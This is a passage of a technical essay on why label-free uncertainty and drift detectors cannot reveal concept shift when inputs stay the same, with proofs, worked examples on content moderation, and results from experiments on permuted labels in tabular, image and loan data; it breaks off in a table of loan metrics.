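Here r stands for random choices, such as the starting weights of an ensemble. D is fixed after training. Dropout makes new random choices each time it runs, so its score varies slightly, but those choices don't depend on the correct label. For a given input, a change in p(y|x) therefore changes nothing on the right-hand side. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that the same limit applies to statistics computed from whole batches of inputs.

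### Allowing for change

A good Bayesian model would allow for the possibility that the rules change. Suppose it includes a 1 percent chance that the old rate no longer applies and that the new one could be anything. The standard deviation then rises from 0.7 to 5.4 points. The larger figure is more realistic, but it reflects how often the model's designer expects the rules to change, so it is the same whether or not they have.

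Even if the model keeps training on new labels, so that D is no longer fixed, its uncertainty may not reveal the problem. Suppose moderators judge 1,000 more of these posts under the new rules and find 50 violations. If the model adds these labels to the old counts, its estimate becomes 50 percent with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The estimate is now 45 points from both the old and new rates, but the stated uncertainty has barely increased.

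Hofman and colleagues ran a more realistic experiment with artificial loan applications. Their model, a forest of ten decision trees, was updated with the correct answer after each prediction. In two of the tests, they suddenly changed the rule for approving loans but kept the distribution of applications the same. In one, the forest never fully learned the new rule, and its uncertainty rose substantially. In the other, the forest learned the new rule, a simple threshold, and its epistemic uncertainty fell to zero. The uncertainty changed in both tests only because the forest was receiving new labels.

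### A posterior that depends on the test input

In a standard Bayesian neural network, the posterior over the weights, p(θ | D), does not depend on the test input x*. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) propose making it depend on x* by using p(θ | x*, D) instead.

If one of a model's two features is constant in the training data, the model can't separate that feature's effect from the intercept, a fixed number that it adds to every prediction. Many combinations of effect and intercept therefore fit the training data equally well, but they give different predictions for a test input in which the feature has a new value. Such an input is a reason for more uncertainty, even without its label.

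Slavutsky and Blei also argue that distance from the training data is a poor guide to risk. For example, a model with one feature might have to learn where the answer switches from "no" to "yes". If the training data cluster around the switch, the model should also do well on distant inputs. If they lie only at the two extremes, it may do badly in between.

Slavutsky and Blei's method starts from a prior over the prediction model's weights. The prior scores each setting of the weights by adding up the log-probabilities that the setting gives to every possible label, for the training inputs and for the new input x*, so it doesn't need the true label of x*. A second network then takes x* and a summary of the training inputs, and outputs an approximate posterior for the weights of the prediction model's last layer. This network needs training on shifted data, which are usually unavailable before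 deployment, so Slavutsky and Blei draw many small random samples from the training set. Some of these contain an unusual mix of inputs by chance, and the method learns to perform consistently across all of them.

Slavutsky and Blei's method was more accurate than three distance-aware alternatives in all six of their image classification experiments. In three of those experiments, 90 percent of the training images were clean and 90 percent of the test images were blurred or had altered contrast. The method also had the lowest average error on three regression datasets. Accuracy is only indirect evidence about uncertainty, but in two artificial problems where Slavutsky and Blei knew the true noise, only their method correctly reproduced its pattern.

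Slavutsky and Blei present this as a method for covariate shift, and its design limits it to that. The practice samples pair old inputs with their old labels, so p(x) varies across them but p(y|x) stays the same, apart from chance variation. The test input affects the posterior only through its features, and once training ends, the second network is a fixed function of x*. A post that looks like the earlier 1,000 therefore gets the same posterior under the old and the new rules.

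### Model bias

A different criticism of epistemic uncertainty concerns data that haven't shifted at all. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual estimates are "fundamentally incomplete". The final version of *Position* appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Its argument starts from a standard decomposition, which for squared error is

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

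Noise is the aleatoric part. Variance is how much the prediction would change with a different training set or different random choices during training. Bias is the error that remains when predictions are averaged over those training sets and random choices. Bias and variance both reflect a lack of knowledge, so both should count as epistemic uncertainty, but an ensemble's disagreement can reflect only variance.

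Suppose the true answer alternates between +1 and −1 too quickly for a network to fit, with no noise. Every member of an ensemble predicts 0, so the epistemic estimate, which measures their disagreement, is zero. If each member also estimates the noise variance from its own errors, it gets 1 instead of the true value of 0, because the errors caused by its poor fit are counted as noise in the data.

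Jiménez and colleagues tested a deep ensemble on an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly with little noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. On the left, the ensemble missed the oscillations, overestimated the noise and gave a low epistemic uncertainty. The researchers also found that an ordinary ensemble misses part of the variance because all its networks share one training set. Disagreement among the networks reflects the random choices made in training, but not how the predictions would change with different training data. To measure both, the researchers drew 20 training sets and trained ten networks on each. The other methods they tested also underestimated epistemic uncertainty.

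Bias and concept shift are separate faults, though both can produce a confident wrong answer. A biased model learned the old relation between inputs and outputs badly, so it makes errors on held-out examples from before deployment. Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias on such examples, and note that error predictors are robust to bias. More data or a more flexible model may reduce it.

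The model of the 1,000 posts doesn't have this fault. Its bias was negligible, since its estimate was within 0.1 points of the true rate. Its stated uncertainty would also pass the test with repeated training sets. If moderators judged many separate groups of 1,000 such posts under the old rules, the estimated rates would typically vary by 0.7 points, as the model's posterior implies. The uncertainty estimate was complete and correct for the old rules, and held-out posts with old labels would only confirm this.

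Jiménez and colleagues call the effect of a shift between training and test data distributional uncertainty and list it as one of five sources of epistemic uncertainty. They add that distance-based methods implicitly capture a form of it, because predictions tend to be less reliable far from the training data. That is reasonable when the inputs change, but a pure concept shift makes predictions unreliable without moving the inputs any farther from the training data. Jiménez and colleagues also advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds. For the posts under the new rules, the estimate of 0.0007 bits is a valid lower bound on 3.8 bits, but it is too loose to give any warning.

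### Performance on unfamiliar inputs

The methods are better at recognising inputs unlike the training data, which is the task researchers most often use them for. Valdenegro-Toro illustrates this with a model trained on a sine wave between −π and π. Outside this range, the model's predictions go wrong and its uncertainty grows. For this reason, the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) counts Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles as detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

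Hofman and colleagues tested 23 methods on this task with two standard image collections, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. "Near" images show new kinds of objects that resemble the known ones, and "far" images are more different, such as close-ups of textures. The table gives the AUROC for some of the methods. The credal wrapper uses the same trained networks as the deep ensemble. It takes the range of probabilities the networks give to each class, and its score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy possible within those ranges.

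| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

All of these scores are well above 0.5, the score from guessing. But the single network accounts for much of this performance, and dropout barely improves on it or does worse. Some methods not in the table failed badly. One that estimates densities scored 0.22 on the far images for CIFAR-10, so it usually ranked familiar images as more unfamiliar than the far ones.

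Results also depend on how the uncertainty score is defined. When Hofman and colleagues replaced entropy with a measure that is zero whenever all ensemble members favour the same class, the deep ensemble's result on the near images for CIFAR-10 fell from 0.90 to 0.80.

Results on medical records are weaker. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a test of an ensemble of five networks, with intensive-care patients as the familiar cases and newborns as the unfamiliar ones. Mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.752, which is modest for two such different groups, while a score based only on the highest class probability reached 0.701.

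Even a perfect result on such a test would say little about changes in the labels. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the best possible score for separating unfamiliar from familiar inputs is the ratio of their densities:

s(x) = p_unfamiliar(x) / p_familiar(x)

This ratio doesn't contain y. A detector that computed it exactly would find unfamiliar posts as well as any detector could, but its scores would stay the same after the platform rewrote its rules.

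How well a method detects unfamiliar images is also a poor guide to how well it identifies its own excess error, even without a shift. Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods on CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about 50 people, which gave them an estimate of the true p(y|x). They ranked the methods by how well their scores identified the excess error, and again by how well they detected unfamiliar images. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the unfamiliar images were similar to the training data and 0.04 when they were very different, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The correlation was also weak on a group of other image datasets, with a median of 0.21, but stronger on a dataset of faces labelled by apparent age, at 0.64 and 0.47.

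## Why inputs alone cannot reveal a change in the labels

The scores in the previous section miss a change in the labels because the new labels don't appear in their formulas. If the inputs stay the same, any other detector that relies on inputs alone will miss the change too, even if it pools thousands of inputs, compares several models or tracks the inputs for a year.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

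Imagine two copies of the platform. In one, the moderators keep the original rules, and in the other they exempt most sarcasm. Users write the same kinds of posts in both. Each copy runs the same detector on a month of posts, x₁ to xₙ, before any moderator has labelled them. The argument rests on two premises:

1. The detector uses only the deployed inputs, the trained model, the old data, and random numbers that don't depend on the new labels.
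2. The deployed inputs, taken together, have the same probability distribution in both worlds.

If the detector uses nothing else, its output is a fixed calculation:

output = φ(x₁, …, xₙ; D, r)

Here D is the old data and the model trained on them, and r is the random numbers. Each possible month of posts has the same probability in both worlds, and the same posts and random numbers produce the same output. The output therefore has the same distribution in both, so the detector raises the alarm equally often with and without the exemption.

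If a detector that uses only the inputs raises a false alarm in 5 percent of months under the original rules, it also raises an alarm in only 5 percent of months under the new ones. Making it more sensitive doesn't help, because a detector that catches 60 percent of exemptions also raises a false alarm in 60 percent of ordinary months.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of changed batches that set off the alarm and the share of unchanged batches that don't. It is 50 percent at both settings, and the AUROC is 0.5 for the same reason, if ties count as half. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading, because if the rules change in one month out of 100, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99 percent of the time.

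The argument holds whatever the detector calculates from the inputs. As Sanderink points out, even disagreement between two models is calculated from the inputs. The idea is familiar enough that Sanderink calls it "folklore", and Zhang and colleagues make the same point with their swap of cats and dogs. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) includes it in its problem statement, which limits detection without labels to changes that involve p(x).

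### How much a small change in the inputs reveals

Real inputs rarely stay exactly the same, so it matters what a detector can do when they change slightly. Let d be the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole batch in the two worlds. Sanderink proves that for any detector of this kind,

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + d) / 2

The proof has two steps. The first is a standard result known as Le Cam's lemma. Suppose the detector computes some summary of the batch, such as the average uncertainty score, and raises the alarm when the summary falls in a set A. Write P₀(A) for the probability of this without the change and P₁(A) for the probability with it. Then

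balanced accuracy = [P₁(A) + 1 − P₀(A)] / 2 = [1 + P₁(A) − P₀(A)] / 2

The total variation distance between the two distributions of the summary is, by definition, the largest possible value of P₁(A) − P₀(A). The difference reaches this maximum when A contains exactly those summaries that are more probable with the change than without it.

The second step, called data processing, shows that the distribution of a summary can't differ more between the worlds than the distribution of the batch does. Any event about the summary is also an event about the batch. For example, "the average score is above 0.3" is true of a particular set of batches. The largest difference in probability over events about the summary is therefore no larger than d, the largest difference over all events about the batch. If the summary also uses random numbers, the same limit holds for each draw of them, and so also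 on average.

If sarcasm rises from 40 to 70 percent of posts, the distance d for a single post is 0.3, which limits balanced accuracy to 65 percent. A detector reaches this limit by raising the alarm whenever the post is sarcastic, which is right in 70 percent of the changed cases and 60 percent of the unchanged ones. With 100 independent posts, a detector that raises the alarm when more than 55 are sarcastic has a balanced accuracy above 99 percent. If the moderators exempt sarcasm and users don't change what they post, d is 0 for any number of posts, and the limit stays at 50 percent.

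Between these extremes, batch size matters a great deal. For independent inputs, the distance for the batch is at most the sum of the distances for the single inputs, a standard bound given in *On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024). If the distance for each of 100 inputs is 0.001, then d is at most 0.1 and no detector can have a balanced accuracy above 55 percent.

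The kind of movement affects how close a detector can come to that figure. Suppose a previously unused emoji starts appearing in one post in 1,000. The chance of seeing it at least once in 100 posts is 9.5 percent, so d is 0.095 and the best balanced accuracy is 54.8 percent. If sarcasm instead rises from 50 to 50.1 percent of posts, the distribution of single posts also moves by 0.001, but d for 100 posts is only about 0.008 and the best balanced accuracy is 50.4 percent.

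*Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) uses a classical rule that the number of observations needed to tell two distributions apart is roughly one divided by the square of their Hellinger distance, another measure of how much they differ. This gives about 1,000 posts for the emoji and about a million for the sarcasm. With that many posts, the best balanced accuracy is 82 percent for the emoji and 84 percent for the sarcasm.

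A large enough batch therefore reveals any fixed shift in the distribution of independent inputs, however small. For a monitor that runs every day and keeps a running total, Sanderink treats the whole sequence of inputs as one batch, so the same limit holds with d measured over the sequence.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A platform may care more about how often its model is now wrong than about whether p(y|x) has changed. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) study when unlabelled inputs are enough to determine this error rate. They assume ideal conditions, in which the old joint distribution and the new input distribution are known exactly. A quantity is identifiable if only one value fits everything that is known. They prove that, if nothing is known about the classifier, its new accuracy is identifiable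 only if the new p(y|x) is.

One direction of the proof is simple. If only one p(y|x) fits, we can compute the classifier's error rate on each input and average over the inputs.

For the other direction, suppose that two versions both fit but differ on some inputs that actually occur. A classifier could predict "permitted" wherever the first version gives a higher probability of a violation than the second, and "violation" wherever it gives a lower one. This classifier would be wrong more often under the first version on every input where they differ, so its overall error rate would differ between the two versions even though the available information is the same.

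In the first version, 75 percent of sarcastic posts break the rules, and in the second, 25 percent do. A classifier that permits all sarcastic posts is wrong about 30 posts in every 100 under the first version and 10 under the second. The platform's model flags all sarcastic posts, so it is wrong about 10 under the first version and 30 under the second.

The result concerns methods that have to work for any classifier, but less information can be enough for a particular one. Suppose the platform knows that 36 posts in 100 still break the rules, but not which ones. A classifier that permits every post then has an error rate of 36 percent, whichever posts those are. The model that flags sarcasm could have an error rate of 16 percent, as under the original rules, or 52 percent, as when the moderators exempted 18 sarcastic posts and banned 18 plain ones.

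Despite this result, methods for estimating accuracy without labels often work well. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, which sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old examples below it equals the model's error rate on those examples. The method then estimates the new error rate as the share of new inputs below the same threshold. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

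If the inputs don't change, however, the share below the threshold doesn't change either. The estimate therefore stays the same after the exemption, while the true error rate rises from 16 to 36 percent. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like any other, must fail on some shifts. It can fail even when p(y|x) doesn't change. In an artificial problem where one feature fully determines the label, they show that the method overestimates accuracy when the range of that feature shrinks.

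### When the inputs change too

In *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) accept that a pure concept shift is unidentifiable without labels. But they argue that unless there is a reason to expect p(x) to stay the same, it is safer to assume that a change in the data will change p(x). This is a reasonable objection to the premise of identical inputs. For example, when a platform exempts sarcasm, some users will notice and write more of it, and others will complain about the new rules in their posts.

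A detector can respond to such movement, but the size of the movement has no fixed relation to the harm, as the sarcasm example shows.

| | Sarcastic posts per 100 | Distance from the old inputs, for one post | Model's errors per 100 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 40 | 0 | 16 |
| Exemption, users don't react | 40 | 0 | 36 |
| Exemption, slightly more sarcasm | 42 | 0.02 | 37.3 |
| No exemption, slightly more sarcasm | 42 | 0.02 | 16.3 |
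| No exemption, sarcasm out of fashion | 10 | 0.3 | 11.5 |

The row with the biggest change in inputs has the lowest error rate. The two rows with 42 sarcastic posts have identical inputs, so the two-world argument applies again. With enough posts, a detector will detect the change from 40 to 42, although the typical sampling error only becomes as small as that change at about 600 posts. But it will raise the alarm equally often in both cases, even though the error rate has more than doubled in only one of them.

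Harmless changes in the inputs are also common. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (Souza, dos Reis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a study of fish behaviour, where a test will detect any consistent change in water temperature, even one too small to affect the fish. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites a study of deployed supply chain models in which every test for a change in the distributions was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

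The opposite problem arises when a detector discards the part of the inputs that changed. Many monitors track only the model's outputs or internal features, because comparing whole images or texts is difficult. Cobb and Van Looveren warn that such features may lack information that was useless for the old task but matters for the new one. Suppose the new rules ban posts that name a private person, which did not matter under the old rules. If users respond by naming fewer people, the posts change but the old model's outputs may not. In terms of the proof, the distance for a summary such as these outputs can be 0 even when d is large.

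### Order, dependence and gradual change

The premise of identical inputs requires the whole batch to have the same joint distribution as before, which can fail even when the distribution of each input on its own is unchanged. Suppose that posts used to be independent, with 40 percent of them sarcastic. After the exemption, users start to match each other's tone, so posts arrive in pairs that are both sarcastic or both plain. Sarcasm still makes up 40 percent of posts on average, but the share of mixed pairs falls from 48 percent to zero. A detector that alerts when ten pairs in a row match would always catch this change, and its false alarm rate would be 0.52¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent.

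Sanderink raises this possibility for stocks, which may start to rise and fall together in a crisis while each stock's own distribution stays the same. A measure of the spread of the uncertainty scores could in principle detect this. It didn't in Sanderink's stock data, where its AUROC was about 0.50, but the theorem doesn't rule out detection in other data.

Dependence can also make detection harder. If N scores each have variance σ² and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their mean is

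σ² · [1/N + (1 − 1/N) · ρ]

If each pair of scores has a correlation of 0.2, the average of 100 scores is about as noisy as the average of five independent ones, and averaging a million scores barely reduces the noise further. When inputs are correlated like this, a bigger batch may not help detect a small change in the average score.

If the labels change gradually, a detector can sometimes infer the change from the inputs. For example, suppose each post is a point on a map, with violating posts clustered in the east and an equal number of permitted posts clustered in the west. Over a year, the two clusters circle each other and swap places. The inputs in December then have the same distribution as those in January, but the labels are reversed. A detector that compares only those two months finds no change, but one that checks the inputs every week can track each cluster and infer that the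 violating posts are now in the west. Souza and colleagues call change with such intermediate stages incremental drift.

This works only if each cluster keeps its label as it moves. If posts in the east break the rules all year, whichever cluster they belong to, each week's map is the same as it would be if the labels had moved with the clusters, but the old model is still right in December. The inputs show that the clusters moved, but we have to assume that the labels moved with them. If the exemption takes effect gradually and users don't react, the clusters don't move at all.

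The order of a model's errors can also be informative. According to *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018), a single abrupt change can leave a long trace in the sequence of errors, which can be an advantage. But a detector needs the labels to compute the errors.

Using the order of the inputs can also lead to false alarms. Souza and colleagues point out that if a feature always rises over time, any two separate periods have different distributions, whether or not anything else has changed. According to *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (2023), the usual tests that compare distributions don't work when the data depend on their own past. A detector then needs a model of how the inputs normally develop, and any error in that model can look like a change.

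### Outcomes that return as inputs

In some applications, the outcome of one prediction becomes part of a later input. Sanderink's model ranks stocks by their expected returns over the next 20 trading days, and its inputs include each stock's recent returns. A return that was the model's target in March is therefore part of its input in April. If the relation between inputs and returns changes in March, the inputs can change a month later. Similarly, when a customer who defaulted on one bank loan applies for another, the default becomes part of the input.

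Inputs that include past outcomes can reveal a concept shift, but only once outcomes from after the shift have been observed. Even then, the warning may be weak if past outcomes are only a small part of the input or if many other things affect them.

Retraining has a similar effect. If a platform refits its error predictor every month with the latest labels, the score for the same post can change from month to month because the labels have changed the predictor. Sanderink therefore applies the theorem to one fitted version at a time and notes that differences between versions may contain further information. In the two-world argument, the old data D would no longer be the same in both worlds.

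A detector can also use information from another source, which Sanderink's theorem explicitly leaves out. The platform wrote the new rules, so it can tell the team that runs the model about them. A hospital can do the same when a medical society changes the definition of a disease. This takes little effort and no statistics, but it works only for changes that somebody announces, and nobody announces that investors have started to value companies differently.

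When p(x) is unchanged, unlabelled inputs can't provide evidence of concept shift on their own, but they can strengthen the evidence from newly labelled data. In simulations of this case, *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) found that adding unlabelled data made a test for concept shift clearly more powerful.

### Caution without detection

A model can also allow for changes that it can't detect, as the Bayesian model did by including a 1 percent chance of new rules. The extra uncertainty may be worthwhile because it can make people check more predictions, but it also makes the predictions less useful in the months when nothing has changed.

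*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* studies this problem for prediction sets, which list all the plausible labels for an input. Suppose the sets must include "violation" for at least 90 percent of the posts that break the rules. Under the original rules, 30 sarcastic and 6 plain posts in every 100 are violations. The way to meet this target with the fewest posts is to list "violation" for all 40 sarcastic posts and a random 24 of the 60 plain ones, 64 in total.

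Now suppose the rules might have changed so that 12 sarcastic and 24 plain posts break them. The same sets would then include "violation" for only 60 percent of the violating posts. To reach 90 percent under both versions of the rules, the platform has to include "violation" for at least 90 of the 100 posts, and choosing those posts at random works as well as any other choice. The "violation" label then gives no information about which posts break the rules.

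The paper proves a general version of this result. It constructs two worlds with the same old labelled data and the same new inputs, but with different typical scores for one class. Any rule that works in both worlds without new labels must produce larger sets than necessary in one of them. This also holds for rules that make random choices, because the same inputs and random numbers produce the same sets in both worlds.

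### Assumptions that restore an answer

These results apply when p(y|x) could have changed in any way. Assumptions about the change reduce the number of possible worlds, sometimes to one. Lang and Liu note that adapting a model to new data is impossible without assumptions, and that the two most common are covariate shift and label shift.

Under covariate shift, p(y|x) stays the same, so we can calculate the new error rate by reweighting the old examples. Each old example gets the weight q(x)/p(x), the ratio of its input's new frequency to its old frequency. When sarcasm rises from 40 to 70 percent of posts, sarcastic posts get a weight of 1.75 and plain ones 0.5. If the old model made 10 errors on sarcastic posts and 6 on plain ones in every 100 old posts, it makes 1.75 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 20.5 errors in every 100 new posts. This works only if every kind of input in the new data also occurred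 in the old data.

According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods that estimate performance without labels commonly assume that p(y|x) stays the same. After the exemption, no input has become more or less common, so a method that reweights inputs gives each one a weight of 1 and returns the old error rate of 16 percent.

Under label shift, the weights are q(y)/p(y) instead, and the new inputs determine them if the class distributions are linearly independent. The two assumptions can give different answers from the same data. At the flu clinic, the error rate was 19 percent under one and 13 percent under the other. They can also agree, as in a problem Garg and colleagues describe, where the inputs of each class follow a bell curve of the same width. If the classes were equally common in training and the classifier's cut-off is halfway between the curves,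 both assumptions give the same error rate, because by symmetry it doesn't matter how common each class has become.

The inputs can sometimes show that label shift is the wrong assumption. At the flu clinic, 90 percent of patients with flu and 20 percent of the others had a cough. If only the frequency of flu changes, the share of patients with a cough has to stay between 20 and 90 percent. A share of 95 percent would rule out pure label shift. A share of 27 percent, as in the earlier examples, fits label shift but doesn't confirm it.

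Inputs alone can't even rule out covariate shift. Combining any new distribution of previously seen inputs with the old p(y|x) gives a possible world in which only the input distribution has changed. Covariate shift is therefore consistent with any such inputs, and support for it has to come from labels or from knowledge of how the data arise.

Guarantees for label-free monitors depend on assumptions too. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor that uses disagreement between models and is meant to respond to harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones. The paper guarantees few false alarms and reliable detection "under certain assumptions". Those assumptions must rule out some choices of p(y|x), since otherwise the monitor would have to distinguish cases that differ only in their labels.

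Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, show how the need for labels can vary even under a single assumption. In their illustration, the data are points in a plane, and the learner knows that either the horizontal or the vertical position is enough to classify both the old and the new points correctly, but not which one. There are three cases:

- The old labels decide the question if only one of the two positions separates the old classes.
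- If both separate them, unlabelled new points may decide it. A position that puts the new points far away from all the old ones can't be the right one.
- If the new points fall close to old ones in both positions, but the two positions imply different labels, neither the old data nor any number of new inputs can decide. A small number of labelled new points can, because the learner only has to find out which of two classifiers makes fewer mistakes.

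## Experiments that change the labels and keep the inputs

Researchers can easily produce a pure concept shift by changing the labels in a test set and leaving every input as it is. Three studies from 2026 tested monitors for tables, images and loans this way.

### Permuted labels in tables

Nguyen and colleagues ran the test on their own monitor, which trains a tabular model to contradict itself. The monitor changes only the decoder, the last part of the model, which turns internal features into class probabilities. It also needs an "anchor", a small set of labelled rows from the training distribution. In the main experiments it worked in four steps:

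1. Record the model's prediction for each of 128 new, unlabelled rows.
2. Adjust the decoder in 50 small steps to reduce the sum of two losses. The first is the average of −log q(y|x) over the anchor, where q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The second is the average of −log q(c|x) over the new rows and over every class c except the prediction from step 1. It falls as the model gives up its earlier predictions.
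3. Record the anchor loss that remains, then reset the decoder.
4. Compare this loss with the losses from 50 earlier runs on batches from the training distribution. Raise the alarm if it would fall among the lowest 5 percent.

If the new rows resemble the anchor, the two goals conflict. A decoder that learns to stop flagging sarcastic posts in the new batch will also stop flagging them in the anchor, where flagging them is usually right, so the anchor loss stays high. If the new rows are unlike the anchor, the decoder can change its answers for them with little effect on its answers for the anchor, so the anchor loss ends up lower. No step uses the true labels of the new rows.

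The monitor works well on the input changes it was designed to detect. Nguyen and colleagues had seven datasets in which a change in the inputs lowered the model's accuracy by more than about 5 points. They built one version of the monitor for each of two tabular models, and on six of the seven datasets the better version detected at least 99 percent of the shifted batches. A general weakness in the monitor therefore would not explain a failure to detect a change in the labels.

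For the new test, the researchers used ten datasets and one of the two models, TabPFN. Some of the datasets consist of images, which a separate network first turned into columns of numbers. The researchers changed each dataset in two ways. They created a label shift by resampling the rows so that the class frequencies became heavily skewed but the distribution of rows within each class stayed the same. They created a pure concept shift by permuting the class names and leaving the rows alone. The table orders the datasets by how much the permutation reduced accuracy.

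| Dataset | Accuracy lost when labels were permuted (points) | AUROC, no shift | AUROC, labels permuted | AUROC, class frequencies changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| PACS | 96.7 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 91.3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Covertype | 87.2 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Bank Marketing | 82.7 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Diabetes Readmission | 77.3 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
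| Credit Default | 66.5 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Adult Income | 64.9 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| Folktables | 61.4 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| UCI Heart | 52.2 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Waterbirds has two classes, land bird and water bird, so permuting the labels swaps them. Accuracy fell by 98.2 points, from about 99 percent to about 1 percent. The monitor's AUROC was 0.56 before and after the swap. On nine of the ten datasets, the AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its no-shift value. Nguyen and colleagues used only two random seeds, so differences this small are weak evidence of a real change.

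The exception is Covertype, a dataset about forest types, where the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.79. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to how they sampled the test rows, which depended on the class labels. Suppose a program draws 90 rows labelled "pine" and 10 labelled "fir". If someone swaps the two labels first, the same program draws 90 rows that were originally labelled "fir", so the inputs change along with the labels. In Covertype the change in the inputs was slight, but the monitor detected it.

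Changing the class frequencies barely affected the model's accuracy, yet the monitor detected this change on seven datasets, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 1.00. It had usually missed the change that ruined the model. The monitor failed to detect the new frequencies in Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission, where the classes have such similar inputs that mixing them in different proportions hardly alters the overall input distribution. The UCI Heart result is hard to interpret because the AUROC was already 0.88 without any shift, due to a quirk in how the researchers had split the data.

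Nguyen and colleagues also tried to make the monitor less sensitive to harmless changes by adding a second signal, the drop in the model's average confidence. The combined monitor raises an alarm only if both signals trigger. Across a slightly larger set of datasets, it stayed silent on 83 percent of harmless shifts instead of 50 percent, and its detection rate for harmful shifts fell only from 80 to 77 percent. But a second condition can only remove alarms, so it can't help detect shifts in which only the labels change.

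### Corrupted and relabelled images

Sanderink compared the two kinds of change on one image classifier, which labelled 93.9 percent of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A second model had learned to predict the classifier's error on each image, and Sanderink averaged these predictions over large batches.

In the first half of the test, the images changed. A public benchmark applies 19 types of corruption to the 10,000 test images at five levels of severity, which gives 95 batches. Sanderink called a batch "broken" if the network's average loss on it was more than twice its loss on clean images, and 78 batches were broken. The average predicted error separated broken batches from the others with an AUROC of 0.955.

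In the second half, Sanderink kept the 10,000 clean images and permuted their labels in 95 random ways. The network's average loss ranged from 0.458, its value with the original labels, to 16.26. The average predicted error was the same all 95 times because the images didn't change. Every comparison between two batches was a tie, so the AUROC was exactly 0.500.

Sanderink ran both halves of the test on seven other label-free methods, including average thresholded confidence, which estimates accuracy from the share of low-confidence inputs, and the rate of disagreement between two networks. This time the task was to identify batches on which the network had low accuracy. On the corrupted images, all seven had an AUROC of at least 0.998, and the average predicted error had an AUROC of 0.982. On the relabelled images, all eight methods scored 0.500. A score computed from the network's true errors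 reached 1.000 in both halves.

Some of the corrupted batches were called "concept shift" because their corruptions could change the correct label. The average predicted error followed the network's loss at least as closely in these batches (rank correlation 0.93) as in the others (0.90). But these corruptions also changed the pixels, which was enough for the method to work, so the result doesn't show that the method detects concept shift.

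Nobody edited the labels in Sanderink's test on stock data, so the experiment's design did not determine the result. The task was to identify days on which the model's ranking of stocks was inversely related to their later returns. The average predicted error had an AUROC of about 0.55 over 1,865 trading days. Over the last 84 of those days it reached 0.75, which Sanderink attributes to a change in the inputs during that period.

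The 0.55 is weaker evidence for the theorem than it may seem, because scores based on the model's past results reached only about 0.51 on the same task over the same 1,865 days. The bad days may have been hard to identify whatever information a method used.

### Flipped loan outcomes

Lenders often wait years to find out whether a borrower will repay, so they have a strong reason to want monitoring metrics that work without outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* tests four such metrics on 1.37 million loans from the American company Lending Club. A simple logistic regression was trained on loans made in 2008 to predict defaults. The metrics were then used to monitor the model on loans from each year up to 2018.

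Two of the metrics use the population stability index (PSI), which is popular in banking. It sorts values into bins and compares the old share p of each bin with the new share q:

PSI = Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

If sarcastic posts rise from 40 to 70 percent, the index is 0.3 · ln(1.75) − 0.3 · ln(0.5), or about 0.38. Anything above 0.2 counts as drift under a common rule of thumb. The study applies the index to the model's scores and to the borrowers' features. The third metric is the entropy of the model's predictions, and the last is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, here the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of the model's confidence.

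The study compares the original data with three altered versions. One adds random noise to three features, including income. Another adds the same noise and also flips up to 20 percent of the outcomes, so that a repaid loan becomes a default or the reverse. The third flips up to 25 percent of the outcomes and leaves the features alone. These are the results for 2013:

| Version of the data | PSI of scores | PSI of features | Entropy | KS statistic |
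|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Noise in the features | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Same noise, 20% of outcomes flipped | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
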